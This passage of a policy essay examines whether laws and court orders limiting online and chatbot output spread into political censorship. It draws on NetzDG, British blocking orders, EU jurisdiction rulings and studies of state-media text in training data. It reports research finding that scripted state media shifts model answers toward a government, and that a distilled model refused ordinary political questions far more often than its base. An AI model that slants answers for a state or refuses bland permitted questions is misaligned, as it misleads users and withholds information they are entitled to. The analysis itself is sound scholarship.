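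Mchangama and Fiss acknowledge that several of these states already had draconian restrictions and could have tightened them without a German example. Vietnam was already sending bloggers to prison. Mchangama and Alkiviadou likewise say it would be misleading to blame Germany for authoritarian laws. But the reports show that governments borrowed the deadlines and fines, and that some used Germany's reputation to defend them. To show that NetzDG increased censorship, one would need to find a government that had planned a milder law until Germany acted.

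Germany also expanded its own law. In June 2020 parliament passed an amendment that required networks to report some criminal posts to the federal police, along with data such as the user's IP address. The law had been about deleting posts, and the amendment also made it a way to identify the people who wrote them. The amendment targeted far-right extremism and hate crime, so it is evidence that such powers expand, but not that governments use them against the opposition.

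### From child abuse images to counterfeit watches

Britain is a clearer example because the same equipment was used for one purpose and then another. In 2004 the internet provider BT introduced Cleanfeed, which disrupted access to websites that a watchdog, the Internet Watch Foundation, had identified as showing child abuse. Film studios later asked the High Court to make BT use the same measures against Newzbin2, a site that helped its members find pirated films (Loeb & Loeb, 2011). The court agreed in July 2011. It was the first order of its kind under British copyright law, according to Out-Law's *High Court forces BT to block links to pirate site*.

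Three years later the same judge, Richard Arnold, ordered the five main providers to block six websites that sold counterfeit Cartier, Montblanc and IWC goods. Parliament had specifically provided for blocking orders in copyright cases but not in trade mark cases. *Cartier vs BSkyB* (Frosio, 2014) explains that the judge relied on the court's general power to grant injunctions and interpreted it in the light of an EU directive.

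The High Court of Justice's *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd & Ors* (2014) notes that after the Newzbin2 case, internet providers stopped opposing copyright orders and negotiated only over the wording. Judges decided most of these cases without a hearing. AI developers may not oppose orders either, and xAI did not reply in the Hamburg case.

In ten years, a system meant to combat one of the worst crimes on the internet had become a routine remedy for luxury brand owners. A working filter makes the next order easier to carry out and makes it hard for a company to argue that blocking is impossible. But selling counterfeits is illegal, a judge ruled on each application, and neither step restricted political speech.

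The British case closest to political control came in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when the government required internet providers to take reasonable steps to block the websites of the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. Ministers used sanctions regulations, without asking a court to rule on particular content. The measure targeted a hostile state's media, not domestic critics, though it did restrict what British readers could see about the war. The British record therefore supports the claim that blocking powers spread, but only weakly supports the fear that they end up being used for political control.

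### State media in foreign models

A state can influence a foreign chatbot without sending its developer an order. For *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, an open collection of text for training models. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with newspaper articles scripted by the Chinese government or with news from an official study app. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent depending on the keyword. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so removing those sites would leave most of the material in place.

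To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an open-weight model whose original training data included little Chinese. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. The original model's answer described China as an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 articles, the answer described it as a democratic country. The answer from a version trained on the same amount of general Chinese web text still described China as autocratic.

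They also asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the same questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which, and chose the Chinese one as more favourable to the government 75 per cent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the time. In a comparison of 37 countries, those with less press freedom tended to get more favourable answers about their governments from commercial models when the
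questions were in the country's own language.

The comparison between countries shows a correlation, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what their models were trained on. Another possible explanation is that people who write in Chinese are more favourable to China. The experiment with Llama 2 makes it less likely that this is the full explanation, because scripted articles changed the answers more than other state-controlled news on the same topics did. Messing, who co-wrote the paper, later repeated the main tests on newer models. All of them still gave more pro-government answers in Chinese than in English, and they had memorised more phrases from state media than the older models had.

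This is good evidence that state power crosses borders through AI, but that influence comes from controlling newspapers and websites, so refusing to issue output orders would not reduce it. The influence also favours governments that can publish the same message thousands of times, which a court order about one association does not do.

Limits on political content can also spread abroad through model weights. Yadav and colleagues tested seven models, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained further on R1's answers. It refused 11.8 per cent of the bland political questions, while Meta's Llama 3.3 of the same size refused 0.9 per cent. DeepSeek's training may have passed on R1's political limits, but the comparison can't rule out other causes.

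### When a company applies one country's rule everywhere

Ball and Hackemann suggest that a developer might apply the strictest country's rules to all its users, because fine-tuning a separate model for each region is expensive. This argument is strong for limits built into the weights but weak for filters and system prompts.

The best example in AI comes from Chinese developers. China's rules for generative AI apply only in mainland China, so a company could in principle offer a less restricted model abroad. Yet the four Chinese models refused most requests about China even when Liu and colleagues prompted them in English. The simplest explanation is that the companies sell much the same model everywhere, so users abroad get the political limits too.

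In June 2020, the video service Zoom suspended or closed accounts in the United States and Hong Kong after the Chinese government objected to online meetings commemorating the Tiananmen crackdown. Zoom said it had no way to block participants by country. It restored the accounts and promised to build a tool that could. A filter that works in only one country would have protected the American users, even though it may seem to help censors.

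Privacy law has also affected users outside the jurisdiction where it applies, though on a smaller scale. The Italian official Guido Scorza asked OpenAI to delete his data under European law, and ChatGPT stopped mid-response when it reached his name, even for American users. No Western developer appears to have publicly admitted applying one government's political restrictions to all its users.

### How far a court's order may reach

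In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice decided two cases, nine days apart, on how far an order against an internet company may extend. In *Google v. CNIL*, the French data protection authority had fined Google €100,000 for refusing to remove links from its search results worldwide under the right to be forgotten. The Court limited the duty to remove links to the EU's member states, but it also required measures that prevent or seriously discourage users there from reaching the links through a foreign version of Google. It noted that many countries have no right to such removal or balance privacy and access to information differently.

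The other case, *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook*, concerned an Austrian politician whom a Facebook user had called a "corrupt oaf", among other insults. The Court held that a national judge may order Facebook to remove identical posts and equivalent ones whose message is essentially unchanged. But the order has to specify elements such as the person's name and the circumstances, so that Facebook can find the posts with automated tools and doesn't have to judge each one.

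That limit is hard to apply to AI output because someone has to judge each new wording. It also comes from a rule that protects companies hosting other people's posts from having to monitor everything. If other courts follow the Munich judges and treat AI answers as the developer's own content, developers may lose that protection. An order against a chatbot could then reach further than one against Facebook.

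The two judgments are similar on territory. In *Google v. CNIL* the Court allowed national authorities to order worldwide removal after weighing the rights involved, and in the Facebook case it said that EU law does not prevent worldwide orders, provided they respect international law. So EU law neither requires nor forbids a global order, and much depends on the national judge.

A judge considering a worldwide order should think about who else could use the same reasoning. If a court in Vienna can decide what Facebook shows in Canada, a court in Ankara can claim the power to decide what Grok tells Canadians about President Erdoğan. This is much less of a worry for child sexual abuse images, which almost every country prohibits. National laws differ most on political statements, so courts should limit orders about them to their own territory unless the claimant shows serious harm elsewhere.

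### Limits that keep an order narrow

Territory is one of seven limits a legislature or court could place on an output order. Each prevents a particular kind of abuse, but most make the order less effective.

| Limit | What it helps to prevent | How it can weaken the order |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Suppression of true statements on the same subject | Paraphrases get through |
| Decision by a judge | Officials deciding what is true | Slower than a ministry's letter |
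| End date | Filters that outlast their purpose | The false claim may return |
| Publication | Secret censorship | Readers learn of the accusation |
| Notice to users | Evasive answers that look complete | Users may guess what is missing |
| Appeal | Mistakes that become permanent | Delay, if the order is suspended meanwhile |
| National scope | One state deciding for others | The claim stays visible abroad |

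The order in the British trade mark case included several of these. Frosio reports that the judge let the internet providers, the website operators and affected subscribers apply to have the order changed or lifted. The page shown in place of a blocked site had to name whoever had obtained the order and tell users about this right. Unlike earlier British blocking orders, which had no end date, this one would expire, provisionally after two years, unless the providers agreed to continue it or the court extended it.

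An end date suits orders against chatbots even better than orders against websites, because developers replace their models so often. A filter written for one model may keep blocking lawful answers even though the model's successor never makes the mistake the filter was meant to prevent. A court could extend an order only if the current model still produces the false statement when a tester switches the filter off. The claimant would have to return to court, but the court could require the developer to pay for the test.

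A right to appeal does little good if the developer, like the British providers, has no reason to use it. In the trade mark case, the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, made written submissions about people the orders might affect. Courts could invite a similar group to do the same whenever a developer doesn't contest an order that concerns politics.

Telling users about an order is probably the best protection against hidden political control. A chatbot could say that a court order bars it from making a particular claim, and could link to the judgment. Users would then know that something was missing, which is often unclear from Chinese models' evasive answers. This would also address the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint that developers steer answers without telling anyone.

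This would do Campact little harm, since the court explained in its judgment that it treated the funding claim as untrue, but it could defeat the purpose of a privacy order. If a court protects someone from reports of an old conviction, a notice beside the person's name reveals that there is something to hide. In such cases the court could publish the judgment without names, and the developer could report how many orders it follows without linking them to particular answers.

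Exact wording conflicts most directly with effectiveness, but a court can word an order precisely if it accepts an imperfect result. Although BT's customers could get around the block on Newzbin2, Arnold considered it worthwhile if it stopped even a minority of them, according to JURIST's *UK court allows blocking of file-sharing site* (2011).

Governments can also leave these limits out. Those that borrowed from NetzDG could copy its deadlines and fines without Germany's independent courts, and a country that copies an output order could likewise omit the safeguards around it. Disclosure rules fail where the government is itself the censor, so Ball and Hackemann want tests that can detect political suppression without the developer's cooperation, as well as a market with many different models. Such a market helps a reader in Vietnam only if the government still allows access to a foreign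 chatbot and the Vietnamese text it was trained on contains more than the official account.
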